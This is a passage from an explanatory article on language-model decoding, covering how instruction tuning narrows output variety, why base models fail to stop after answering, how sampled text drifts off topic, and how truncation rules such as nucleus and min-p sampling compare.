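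In one experiment, the base version of Llama-3-70B wrote most of each response. Whenever its most probable next token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word instead. Most of these interventions came early in the response, and the branching factor dropped quickly. A few words from a tuned model were enough to narrow the range of text the 70B model was likely to write, without any change to its parameters.

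Part of the drop may come from the method itself, because the small model takes over at exactly the steps where the base model is most uncertain. After those steps, the base model needed little help, which is more informative than the drop. This fits the document-type explanation, since adding "Answer:" to a question had a similar effect.

The stage of training that narrows the output most differs between models. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, training on example answers reduced the branching factor for stories by 42%, and later training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers reduced it by 21%. In the 13-billion version, the first stage reduced it by 15% and the second by 26%. In a third set of models, example answers lowered it from 4.05 to 2.35, and preference training then lowered it slightly, to 2.17. So training on example answers can cause much of the narrowing by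 itself, with no reward for good answers. It uses the same loss function as the original training, but the text is much less varied.

### Predicting and acting

If a model has to cover a wide range of text to predict well, narrowing that range should make its predictions worse. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with versions trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people prefer. The study measured how well each model predicted nine collections of text, including webpages, research papers and news. The RLHF versions consistently predicted worse, even on conversations with chat assistants. Training both kinds of model further on each collection did not close the gap.

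The tuned models concentrated their probability on a single next token mainly when they continued their own output. In that case, their most probable next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. On text that people had written, the tuned models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did.

Li and colleagues also drew 100 outputs for each of 80 prompts. On average, a quarter of a tuned model's outputs for a prompt shared at least one passage about a sentence long. For a question about the differences between Python and JavaScript, nearly all of the tuned model's outputs followed the same sequence of shared passages. The base model's outputs had no such sequence in common, even when the researchers restricted its sampling further to make the two models' overall variety of wording similar.

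They suggest that these shared passages work as an outline. To write a long, coherent answer, a model has to keep its own later text predictable, whereas a predictor of documents has to preserve the real uncertainty about what comes next. Asking a base model to behave like an assistant doesn't remove this uncertainty, because prompts almost never fully specify the text that should follow.

Li and colleagues propose that a model of fixed capacity cannot avoid some trade-off of this kind. The case for this is weaker than the case that current models have such a trade-off. A model could in principle predict webpages broadly and answer narrowly, if the opening of the text always made clear which was wanted. A perfect predictor of a collection that contained both webpages and clearly marked assistant conversations would do both. The tuned models they tested had not kept both abilities, but this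 could be a result of how developers tuned them.

### Counting whole outputs

The branching factor is an average per token, so it doesn't measure how long the outputs are. A model with a branching factor of 2 that always stops after 10 tokens has about a thousand effective outputs. One with a branching factor of 1.5 that always stops after 40 tokens has about 11 million.

Cheng and colleagues propose a measure called *canopy entropy* that accounts for output length. It adds up the entropy at every step of an output, including the uncertainty about whether to stop, and averages the total over many outputs and prompts. They prove that this average equals the joint entropy of an output's length and content, given the prompt. The exponential of canopy entropy can be read as the effective number of complete outputs.

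Tuning nearly always lowered the branching factor per token in the models tested, but by very different amounts. On mathematics, it fell from 5.31 to 1.51 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 4.98 to 1.15 for Gemma-3-12B. For Qwen3-8B it fell only from 1.23 to 1.16, because the base version was already very narrow. A base model is therefore not wide on every task. The Qwen result would make sense if Qwen3's training text contained many mathematical questions followed directly by answers, as Liu and colleagues suspect of the earlier Qwen2.5 models.

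For whole outputs, the results on stories were mixed:

| Model | Branching factor, base | Branching factor, tuned | Canopy entropy, base | Canopy entropy, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.03 | 2.11 | 445 | 454 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.24 | 3.07 | 1320 | 471 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8.68 | 2.16 | 692 | 892 |

Gemma's tuned version has a quarter of the branching factor of its base version but a larger canopy entropy, because it continues for longer and varies more in when it stops. The change for Qwen is within the margin of error. Tuning therefore shrinks the space of possible outputs at each step, but not always for complete texts. Some of the base models' short outputs came from completion traps and were not stories.

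Cheng and colleagues then asked how much of the uncertainty about tokens becomes variety in meaning. They used a separate model to represent the meaning of each output as a list of numbers, and measured how far apart the lists for the same prompt were. After they controlled for length, task and model family, the relationship between uncertainty per token and variety in meaning was nearly three times as strong in tuned models as in base models. At average levels of uncertainty, the tuned models' outputs still varied less in meaning than the base models' did. This correlation doesn't explain the difference, but it suggests that much of a base model's branching changes the wording more than the content.

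### What does narrowing remove?

Tuning narrows the range of text a base model produces, which does no harm if it removes only irrelevant text. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that this is mostly what happens. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on 434 short questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions, mostly from internet forums.

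The chat model's answers to a question shared about two to three times as much vocabulary with one another as the base model's did. To find out what the chat answers left out, the researchers drew five base outputs for each one and had GPT-4 judge how much of each output's information the chat answer contained. When a base output contained information the chat answer lacked, GPT-4 usually rated that output as unhelpful. One of the base outputs shown in the paper is a block of formatted data that is of no use to the person asking.

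Lake and colleagues found that much of the useful variety had moved into individual answers. On the controversial questions, the base model mostly argued for yes or no, and different samples took different sides. The chat model usually presented both sides in one answer, which was about eleven times as long on average. The researchers call this a change from distributional pluralism, where the variety is spread across samples, to Overton pluralism, where one response covers a range of reasonable views. This is a clear improvement for a user who reads a single response.

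The main weakness of the evidence is that GPT-4, itself a tuned model, rated both whether information was missing and whether the output was helpful. If it tends to mark down unusual answers, it would have rated useful but odd content as unhelpful. The result also comes from one small model and from questions where more information usually makes a better answer.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, chose tasks where variety matters. At each of two sizes, they compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four tuned versions. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models strongly favored 7, and Meta's tuned version gave it most of the time. The base models also gave 7 most often, but their answers were far more evenly spread. In sequences of ten numbers, the base models repeated numbers about as often as a random process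 does, while the tuned models avoided repeats.

The same predictability led to losses in games. In rock-paper-scissors, the models played against a program that had access to their move probabilities and always chose the move most likely to win. A perfectly random player would break even. The 70B base model lost 15 percentage points more rounds than it won, and Meta's tuned version lost 50 more. In a hiding game against a similar opponent, the base model won 51 points more than it lost, and the tuned version lost 38 points more than it won.

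West and Potts also had people judge four-line poems by the 70B base model and two tuned versions. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on all four topics, but it never won for pleasantness. It won only one contest for overall preference, and judges usually ranked its poems low on that measure. Its poem about coffee deals with adenosine and synapses, while the tuned models wrote about aromas and mornings. A model that often produces strange text may be more likely to write something original. The experiment was small, with five poems per model on each topic.

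These findings are compatible with those of Lake and colleagues. A long answer can contain several views on a controversial question, so samples can all look alike without losing anything useful. But a player in a game can make only one move per round, and a request for one random number calls for a single number. On such tasks the variety has to be across samples, and narrowing the range of outputs removes it. Someone who asks for an explanation of the moon landing loses little from this narrowing, because one good explanation is enough and a page of further requests is no substitute for it.

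## Why does it not stop once it has answered?

A base model can produce the answer a user wanted and then keep writing, as Llama 3.1 405B did after naming the right president. The end-of-text token would stop it, but that token marks the end of a document, so it follows an answer only when the document ends there.

A model trained without this token cannot learn to stop. *Semantics of the Unwritten* (Bai, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a Chinese version of GPT-2 that had never seen the token and always wrote until it reached the length limit. After further training on 1,615 school essays, each followed by an end-of-text token, the model ended 76% of its essays on its own. This rose to 93% when the researchers also marked the end of every paragraph.

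Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, describe a model whose continued training left the end-of-text token out of the loss. Scores improved on nearly every benchmark, but on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, the score fell by 47%, to 25.14. The model often gave the correct answer and then kept writing. The drop came from the missing feedback on that one token rather than from worse reasoning. With the token back in the loss and the same training data, the score was 66.44, higher than before the continued training.

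### Joining and cutting documents

Models train on sequences of a fixed length, such as 2,048 tokens, but few documents are exactly that long. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual solution, which is to join all the documents into one stream, often with an end-of-text token after each, and cut the stream into equal pieces. In its example, five documents have 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens, and each sequence holds 8. The cuts come after tokens 8, 16 and 24 of the stream and split the three longest documents.

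The end-of-text token is rare in such a stream. RefinedWeb, a collection of web text that Ding and colleagues used, has about a billion documents and fills 260 million sequences of 2,048 tokens, so an end-of-text token appears about once every 530 tokens. An explanation of the moon landing in a few sentences might take 60 tokens.

Cutting a document across two training sequences can separate its ending from the text that explains it. If a question is in one sequence and its answer in the next, the model learns from the answer and the end of the page without the question. The cut itself doesn't teach the model a false ending, because no end-of-text token goes there.

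Ding and colleagues prove that this can matter even with unlimited data. They use an artificial process in which the first token is randomly 0 or 1 and each later token usually copies it. A model trained on sequences without the first token predicts whole sequences worse than one trained on whole sequences, although the gap closes as more tokens become visible. A model could therefore match its training sequences exactly and still predict documents imperfectly.

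They also trained models on sequences that kept documents whole wherever possible. These models did better on several kinds of task, including reading comprehension, but the tests did not cover whether they stopped after answering, so we can only guess whether cutting documents makes models run on.

Some methods put end-of-text tokens in places where no document ends. In *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language*, Vreš, Arčon and colleagues (2026) describe training a model for Slovene. They split long documents at the ends of sentences, paragraphs or sections, then filled the unused space in each sequence with end-of-text tokens. A section from the middle of a book can then be followed by a row of these tokens. If the loss includes these tokens, the model learns that a text may end wherever a section does.

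In a packed training sequence, the end-of-text token is followed by another document. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) discusses masking, which can prevent the model from using one document to predict the next. With or without masking, a program that ignores the end-of-text token will probably get the start of a new document, quite possibly about something else.

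### What comes after an answer

On a forum, the text after an answer is often a comment, a thank-you or a second answer. On an exercise sheet it is the next question, and on many other pages it is a list of links and a footer. The end-of-text token comes after all of this.

Worked examples in the prompt make the effect easy to see. Cheng and colleagues repeated their experiments with five examples in each prompt and found that base models frequently went on to write more pairs of questions and answers. Their figures for the entropy of whole outputs and the entropy per token imply these average lengths, in tokens, for mathematics questions:

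| Model | Base, no examples | Base, five examples | Tuned, no examples | Tuned, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 270 | 1,200 | 260 | 130 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 360 | 1,850 | 190 | 170 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 320 | 1,900 | 380 | 120 |

The examples made the base models' outputs four to six times as long, while the tuned models' outputs became shorter. The prompt has already followed an answer with a new question five times, so there is little reason to expect the document to end after the sixth answer, even though a person would take the examples as a sign that a short answer is enough. A perfect predictor would presumably continue too.

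### A small chance at every sentence

Suppose the model has the same chance q of stopping after each sentence. The probability that it writes exactly n more sentences after the answer is (1 − q)ⁿ × q, and the average number of extra sentences is (1 − q)/q. That average is 49 if q is 2% and one if q is 50%.

Bai and colleagues measured something close to q for the smallest English GPT-2, using stories people had posted on Reddit. Where the human writer had stopped, the model gave the end-of-text token a typical probability of about 1 in 100. After further training on such stories, this rose to about 1 in 4. If the probability stayed at 1% after each paragraph, the model would add 99 paragraphs on average, whereas the human stories had about 12 in total. The low figure may be correct, because a story on a webpage is often followed by comments.

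A line break after the last paragraph reduced the probability of stopping to about 1 in 26,000. The probability stayed almost as low even after training on stories that ended with a line break, which suggests a fault in the set-up.

Small errors in q greatly change the length of the output but barely affect the loss. If the true chance of stopping is 4% and the model gives 2%, the average number of extra sentences rises from 24 to 49. The expected loss rises by only 0.008 at each sentence boundary, or about 0.0004 per token in sentences of 20 tokens. Training therefore does little to correct these errors.

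A fixed q is also too simple, because the chance of stopping depends on the kind of document. Suppose half of the documents that fit the text so far have a 50% chance of ending at each sentence, and the other half have a 2% chance. The overall chance of stopping right after the answer is 26%. But each sentence the model adds makes the second kind of document more likely, just as each extra question made an exercise list more likely. After five extra sentences, the chance of stopping is under 4%. The model adds 25 extra sentences on average, compared with fewer than three if the chance had stayed at 26%.

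### Output that never ends

With plain sampling, even a small chance of stopping at each step ends the text eventually. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) show in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that other decoding methods can remove this guarantee.

A model is called *consistent* if it gives infinitely long texts a total probability of zero. Many neural networks keep their internal values within fixed limits, so the probability of the end-of-text token never drops below some positive number ξ. The probability of writing t tokens without stopping is then at most (1 − ξ)ᵗ, which shrinks to zero as t grows.

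A decoding method is *incomplete* if it considers only some of the tokens at each step. Greedy decoding, beam search and nucleus sampling are incomplete, and so is top-k sampling, which draws from the k most probable tokens. Welleck and colleagues prove that there is a consistent model from which such a method produces endless text every time. Their proof constructs a small network that always ranks the end-of-text token last, so a method that always leaves out the lowest-ranked token can never pick it.

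This proves that endless text is possible but not that it is common. However, the end-of-text token doesn't have to rank last to be removed. If it has a probability of 2% at the end of each sentence, and more probable tokens add up to 90%, nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 removes it every time, and the average number of extra sentences goes from 49 to infinity. Greedy decoding stops only if this token is the most probable one. A perfect predictor would have the same problem, because the decoding method causes it.

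The experiments used models that are tiny by current standards. Two kinds of recurrent network, an older design than GPT's, continued sentences from Wikipedia. With plain sampling, every output ended within 1,500 tokens. With greedy decoding, 12% of outputs from one kind and 1.5% from the other reached that limit without ending. A 117-million-parameter GPT-2, further trained on Wikipedia, reached its limit of 500 tokens in 38% of greedy outputs. The printed examples of unending text mostly repeat a phrase.

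Welleck and colleagues' remedy for greedy decoding and beam search is a *self-terminating* model, which calculates the end-of-text probability differently:

P(end at step t) = 1 − s₁ × s₂ × … × sₜ

The network computes each s, which can be at most 1 − ε for some small positive ε. The product of these values shrinks towards zero, so the probability of ending rises at every step towards 1. This reduced GPT-2's failures from 38% to zero, but the model predicted text noticeably worse. Its perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token, where lower is better) rose from 20.9 to 27.3.

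Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, explain why a steady rise is wrong for language. Suppose the training text contains "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl." The probability of ending should be high after "boy" but drop sharply once the sentence continues. Their version allows this:

P(end at step t) = sₜ + (1 − sₜ) × (1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ)

Here sₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the text so far. The probability can go up and down, but it can't fall below 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, which rises towards 1. Choi and colleagues prove that the output always ends when it is generated with greedy decoding, beam search, top-k sampling or nucleus sampling.

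In practice, the guarantee can have little effect until the output is very long. With ε at 0.00001, which gave the best predictions, a small GPT-2 had a perplexity of 20.69, about the same as the ordinary model's 20.72. But 23% of its greedy outputs still ran past 1,000 tokens, compared with 27% for the ordinary model, a difference well within the variation between training runs. At that setting, the minimum probability of ending is 1% after 1,000 tokens and doesn't reach 50% until about 69,000. A larger ε of 0.0005 cut the share of outputs running past 1,000 tokens to 7% but raised the perplexity to 21.63. Sampling from the ordinary model's two most probable tokens reduced its share to zero.

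Newer base models nearly always stop when sampling is loose. Cheng and colleagues found that, without worked examples, between 0.05% and 4.3% of base model outputs reached the 4,000-token limit, depending on the model and task. For tuned models, the highest rate was 0.12%.

Further training doesn't always prevent the problem. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes how NVIDIA-Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, which had training beyond the base stage, responded to a meaningless string of characters. The model wrote that it should ask the user for clarification, then produced more than 19,000 tokens of analysis until it reached the limit.

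### Stopping too soon

A model can also produce the end-of-text token too early, as in the empty replies to coding prompts that ended with a closing code mark. If documents in the training text tend to end after such a mark, a perfect predictor would also return nothing.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports both kinds of failure in one model, Olmo-3-7B. When its response to a mathematics problem opened with a single line break, the next word was "Problem" 24% of the time and "Answer" 29% of the time. Only 1% of the "Problem" responses reached the right answer, compared with 14% of the "Answer" responses. One response printed in the paper contains only the label "Answer:".

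Cheng and colleagues found that, when given no worked examples, tuned models generally wrote longer outputs than base models. For stories, their figures imply an average of about 330 tokens for the base version of Gemma-3-12B and 1,120 for the tuned version. The pattern was reversed for Llama-3.1-8B, with about 660 tokens for the base version and 440 for the tuned one, partly because 3% of the base outputs ran to the 4,000-token limit. Tuned models' responses also varied less in length. The same base model can stop after one line and then fill several pages on the next attempt, so it is misleading to say that base models simply write too much.

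### Stop sequences in benchmarks

Benchmark scores often don't show whether a model can stop on its own, because the testing program stops it. The program ends generation as soon as a chosen piece of text, called a *stop sequence*, appears. If each example in a prompt begins with "Question:", a tester can use that word as the stop sequence, and the program will stop the model before it writes any extra questions.

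Some papers describe these stopping rules in detail. In *PAIR* (2026), a study of faster ways to run language models on long texts, the prompt asks for reasoning and then "Final Answer:". After those words, the program stops at what the paper calls a "post-answer ramble boundary" or once the model has written at least 24 words. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025), one rule ends the reasoning as soon as the text reaches "The final answer is:".

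These rules are reasonable for comparing how well models solve problems, and *PAIR* applies the same procedure to all the models it compares. But the scores don't measure what a user would see without them. The scores can also hide faults in training. The missing end-of-text loss that Li and colleagues traced at Baidu was noticed because the extra text lowered a benchmark score. If the testing program had cut each output right after the answer, the score might have stayed high and nobody would have had a reason to check the loss.

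## Why does sampled text drift off the subject?

In the GPT-2 Large sample, the unicorns became cattle in the first generated sentence. A perfect predictor would also change the subject sometimes, because people digress and a webpage can run one article after another. But a news story about talking unicorns would rarely move on to cattle and then to lunch. Plain sampling at temperature 1 doesn't alter the model's probabilities, so the drift must come from errors in those probabilities rather than from the decoding method.

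### The unreliable tail

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and in most contexts nearly all of them would be nonsense. Holtzman and colleagues use "unreliable tail" to mean the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a low probability but together have too much. If 40,000 tokens make no sense at some point in a text, and the model gives each a probability of one in four million, their combined probability is 1%.

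If each token has a 1% chance of not making sense, the probability that n tokens in a row all make sense is 0.99ⁿ, which is 55% for a 60-token answer and 13% for a 200-token answer. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) uses the same figures to describe a common criticism of these models. As with the gibberish in the spam example, training does little to remove the 1% because it adds only 0.01 per token to the loss.

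To measure the problem, Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of 5,000 webpages for up to 200 tokens, and calculated the perplexity of each text under GPT-2 itself. Plain samples had a perplexity of 22.73, compared with 12.38 for human text. As in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the model assigned its own plain samples a lower probability than human text.

| Text | Perplexity | Texts ending in a loop (%) | Similarity to human text |
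|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28 | |
| Temperature 1 | 22.73 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86 | 0.08 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36 | 0.97 |

The last column comes from a classifier used to distinguish human from generated text, based on the model's probabilities and people's ratings of how typical each text seemed. A score near 1 means the classifier could hardly distinguish the two.

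The argument for nucleus sampling is that the number of sensible next tokens varies widely. After "The president of the United States in 2006 was", very few tokens make sense, but after "She opened the box and found a", hundreds do. Top-k sampling keeps the same number of tokens in both cases, so a small k removes good words from the second sentence and a large k allows nonsense in the first. Nucleus sampling changes how many tokens it keeps, usually from one to about a thousand.

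Nucleus sampling did best in the table, but only slightly better than top-k with k = 640. The similarity scores also depend on an adjustment. Top-k and nucleus sampling at first scored close to 0 because truncation gives most human texts a probability of zero, so Holtzman and colleagues mixed some of the original distribution back in before scoring them again. Nucleus sampling still allowed some drift, and in a printed continuation of a story about stranded whales, the model began to confuse the whales with birds.

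### How one odd token changes what follows

In human writing, an unlikely word is usually there for a reason, and the sentences after it often explain it. When the program draws an unlikely word by chance, the model continues the text as if a writer had chosen that word deliberately. This is another case of the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe.

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen et al., 2019) includes a press release about the company Bluepoint Games, written by a model trained on news text. Within a few sentences the company's name changes to BlueKai, then BluetoothQ Interactive and finally BlueMountain, and its base moves from Vancouver to Redwood City. The researchers chose prompts that had led to unusually long outputs, so the drift here is probably worse than in a typical sample.

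The general problem is *exposure bias*. In training, a model predicts each token of a human text from the human tokens before it, a method called teacher forcing. In generation, the earlier tokens are the model's own. If one of them is a mistake, the text resembles the training text less closely, which may make further mistakes more likely. Exposure bias can multiply errors, but it doesn't cause the first one. A perfect predictor would have no exposure bias, because its texts would have the same distribution as human ones.

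Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, make the claim precise with a result from imitation learning, the study of programs that learn by copying an expert. Let ε be the model's average error per token when it continues human text, and let R be its total error over T tokens of its own text, in excess of what a perfect predictor would have. Then:

Tε ≤ R ≤ T²ε

With T = 200 and ε = 0.001, the total lies between 0.2, if errors don't accumulate, and 40, if each error spoils everything after it.

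They tested this on the smallest GPT-2, which continued 20,000 Wikipedia passages to a length of up to 512 tokens. Measuring error requires the true probabilities of human text, which nobody has, so they substituted those of a GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia. They report that total error grew nearly in proportion to the square of the length.

With plain sampling, the total error was only 39% above the lower limit, far below the upper limit, which for 512 tokens is 512 times the lower one. The results also fit poorly with an account of drift. Excess error was higher with nucleus sampling (49%) than with plain sampling, and lowest at a temperature of 1.2 (25%). It was highest with greedy decoding and beam search, which mostly produced repetition. The measure therefore seems to track repetition better than drift. The stand-in may also be unreliable on odd text, since it too learned only from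 human prefixes.

### Do models recover?

If a model's errors lead to more errors, it should write much better after human text than after its own. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a model trained on Wikipedia. The model received the first 20 tokens of an article, then either the next stretch of the real article or a stretch it had written itself, and continued for 20 tokens.

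Whether the earlier text came from a human or the model made very little difference. On automatic measures of quality and variety, human text improved the continuation by about 1% at most, and the advantage did not grow as the earlier text got longer. On a scale of 0 to 5, people rated the continuations 3.61 after 60 tokens of human text and 3.59 after 60 tokens of the model's text. Even when the researchers shuffled the words of a human passage, one measure of quality fell by only 6% to 10%, and the effect faded as the model wrote more. They call this self-recovery and suggest that it stops errors from accumulating.

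This is good evidence against a rapid collapse but doesn't rule out drift. The continuations were short, and a model can recover its grammar without recovering the facts or the subject. One continuation of the model's own text about an air force officer reads smoothly but has him teaching in "Moth City" and flying Japanese fighter planes. The raters noticed a little of this, and the advantage of human text rose to about 3% when they judged how well the continuation fitted what came before. Some of that rise may reflect the poorer quality of the text they were comparing the continuation with.

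The calculation that gives 13% also assumes that every token carries the same, independent risk and that no mistake is ever repaired. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that only a small share of tokens, the "key" ones, hold a long text together. With k key tokens out of n, it replaces the single error rate with two:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If 20 of 200 tokens have an error rate of 1% and the rest have a rate of 0.05%, the chance of no error is 75%. Almost all of the improvement over 13% comes from the lower average error rate, since a uniform rate with the same average, 0.145%, also gives 75%. Separating the two kinds of token makes much difference only if key tokens become rarer as texts get longer, or if errors in the other tokens don't matter. The paper's other point, that models often correct themselves partway through a text, is a stronger objection to the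 13% figure.

Picking a token can also remove small errors. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) suggests that models achieve perfect accuracy on simple tasks because each step ends in one definite token. If the right token has a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.99, greedy decoding picks it either way, and the small error doesn't carry over to the next step. This helps much less when hundreds of words could come next and the program samples among them.

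Bachmann and Nagarajan criticize the compounding argument for a different reason. It assumes that the model has learned accurate next-token probabilities and that the fault lies in generation. They designed a simple path-finding task in which training itself fails. Because the model always sees the correct earlier steps during training, it can learn to read each next step off the previous one and never learn to choose the first, which requires planning. They suspect that learning to write stories may involve similar difficulties. If so, some drift occurs because the model never had a plan, not because it sampled an unlucky token.

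### Does uncertainty rise or fall over a long text?

Drift should show up as a change in the entropy of the next-token distribution. Human text is about equally hard to predict at its beginning and its end, so a perfect predictor's uncertainty would stay roughly level. Braverman and colleagues sampled more than 500 continuations of news articles from GPT-2 at temperature 1. On human text, the model's perplexity was 23.7, which is roughly the number of plausible choices for the next word. By the 700th word of its own text, the effective number of choices had risen to 61.2. Three other models showed the same pattern, and the smallest rise was from 28.1 to 34.7.

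They also prove that a low training loss can't rule this out. Their example is a model that predicts perfectly, except that at each word it has a small chance of switching to random words for good. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the loss rises by only about 0.001 per word, but 63% of texts have turned to gibberish by the thousandth word.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, suggest why a real model might behave a little like this. Language contains many rare words and ideas, and a model has to give them some probability even if they appeared only once in its training data. If the program draws one, the model has few examples on which to base its next prediction. The paper repeats the measurement on newer base models, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, with up to 1,024 tokens of Wikipedia articles, stories and code. Entropy still rose as the samples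 got longer, while the models' loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly.

This appears to contradict Yang and colleagues, who found that the branching factor usually falls as an output grows. But the two studies' decoding settings differ in a way that matters. Cao and colleagues sampled from the whole distribution, whereas Yang and colleagues used nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, which removes most of the rare tokens that could derail a text. Yang and colleagues also calculated entropy from the remaining tokens only, so their figures would not fully capture a growing tail. The choice of models does not explain the contradiction, because both studies include base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with up to 70 billion parameters.

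The prompts differ too. Many of the outputs in Yang and colleagues' study were answers to questions or responses to instructions, which may well become more predictable as they go on. There is less reason to expect this of an open-ended Wikipedia article or story. Truncation seems the more likely cause of most of the disagreement, but a fair comparison would need the same prompts with and without truncation.

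A falling branching factor doesn't show that a text has stayed on the subject either, because a model can settle into predictable text about the wrong thing. After Yang and colleagues put random tokens into the text, the branching factor fell again, much as quality recovered in the experiments with shuffled words.

### Which tokens should the program remove?

Lowering the temperature also shrinks the tail. In the example with 40,000 nonsense tokens, suppose that ten sensible tokens share the other 99% equally. Temperature alone would then have these effects:

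| Temperature | Chance of nonsense at each token | Chance of 200 sensible tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 8.0% | 1 in 16 million |
| 1 | 1.0% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 0.24% | 62% |
| 0.7 | 0.004% | 99% |

Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 at temperature 1 would remove all the nonsense and keep all ten sensible tokens. But *Top-H Decoding* (2025) points out that it works badly at high temperatures, because the distribution becomes so flat that very unlikely tokens get into the set. Suppose one sensible token has a probability of 0.9 and 10,000 nonsense tokens share the rest equally. At temperature 1, nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 keeps only the sensible token. At temperature 2, the sensible token's probability falls to 3%, so nucleus sampling has to keep about 9,000 nonsense tokens as well to reach 0.9.

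A newer rule, *min-p*, avoids this by comparing each token with the most probable one. With min-p set to 0.1, the program drops every token less than a tenth as likely as the top token. At temperature 2, each nonsense token in this example is still 300 times less likely than the sensible one, so the program drops them all. The rule's weakness is that its cutoff depends only on the top token's probability. If the top token has 20% and 8,000 tokens share the other 80% equally, min-p drops all 8,000 and the program can only pick the top token.

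Nguyen and colleagues, who introduced min-p in 2024, reported that it gave better and more varied text than other methods. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch reanalyzed the data in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) and disagreed. The original analysis had left out the third of the human ratings that covered sampling with temperature alone. When they included these ratings and corrected for the number of comparisons, min-p was significantly better in only one of 12. In written comments, more raters preferred temperature alone than preferred min-p.

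Schaeffer and colleagues also tested base and instruction-tuned versions of nine models on grade-school mathematics problems at 31 temperatures. They tried the same number of settings for each sampling method, since a method with more tuning attempts tends to reach a higher best score. With equal tuning, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the other methods. With a different prompt format, it came out ahead on two of 12 models. In a second human study by Nguyen and colleagues, min-p had an advantage mainly at high temperatures, where every method scored worse than it could at lower ones.

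Later work also finds the largest differences between sampling rules at high temperatures. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) compared several rules with greedy decoding on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. At temperature 1, Llama 3 beat greedy decoding in 49.6% of comparisons when it used nucleus sampling, 53.4% with min-p and 58.6% with min-k, the paper's own rule, whose cut-off is designed not to depend on the temperature. At a higher temperature, nucleus sampling won no comparisons, while min-p still won 51.6%.

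High temperatures are useful when someone wants many different attempts at a problem. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) tested a small Qwen3 model on questions about what the characters in a story believe. With min-p, temperature 2 did better than 1.5, both for single attempts and for up to 64 attempts. The paper notes that min-p can only remove variety, so any added variety has to come from the temperature.

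There is little evidence that the newer truncation rules beat a well-chosen temperature for getting a single answer. In Yang and colleagues' exam results for the base Llama-3-70B model, a temperature of 0.6 without truncation gave 74%, about the same as the 72% from truncation at temperature 1. The best evidence for truncation is still the 2019 comparison on open-ended text, which used a much weaker model and only a few temperatures.

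### What less drift costs

None of these methods distinguishes bad rare tokens from good ones. A surname, a technical term or an unexpected turn in a story may be as improbable as nonsense, and the program removes them all. Cao and colleagues measured this effect as the loss on human text, which rises when a model stops covering some of what people write. In their tests, every reduction of the temperature from 1 towards 0.8 lowered the entropy of the samples and raised this loss. Instruction tuning did the same, and in some of the largest models it lowered the entropy below that of human text.

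They prove that the trade is avoidable in principle. Their procedure adjusts the probability of each candidate token according to how uncertain the rest of the text would be if the program chose it:

new probability ∝ p¹⁺ᵅ × exp(−α × future entropy)

p is the token's original probability, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. With a positive α, a rare name that leads to an ordinary sentence loses less probability than an equally rare token that leads to text that is hard to predict. Given accurate forecasts of future entropy, the adjustment lowers the entropy to the right level without raising the loss. But it requires a separate forecasting model for every token in the vocabulary at every position, so Cao and colleagues describe it as impractical. An earlier version by Braverman and colleagues, which used only the entropy one step ahead, reduced the rise in entropy in a small recurrent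 network and slightly improved the network's predictions.

The usual methods of reducing drift cause looping when pushed far enough. Holtzman and colleagues counted a text as looping if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. This happened in 0.22% of GPT-2's plain samples and 0.66% of those at temperature 0.9. When they kept only the 40 most probable tokens and also lowered the temperature to 0.7, it happened in 8.86%. Texts sampled with those last settings had a perplexity of 3.48, meaning GPT-2 assigned them a much higher probability than typical human writing.

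## Why does choosing the most probable words produce repetition?

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, causes far more loops than sampling does. Holtzman and colleagues found that 73.66% of GPT-2 Large's greedy texts ended in a loop, compared with under 0.3% of its plain samples and under 0.3% of human texts. Beam search with 16 candidate texts looped 28.94% of the time. In one beam search continuation of the story about stranded whales, the same 50% rise appears four times in two sentences.

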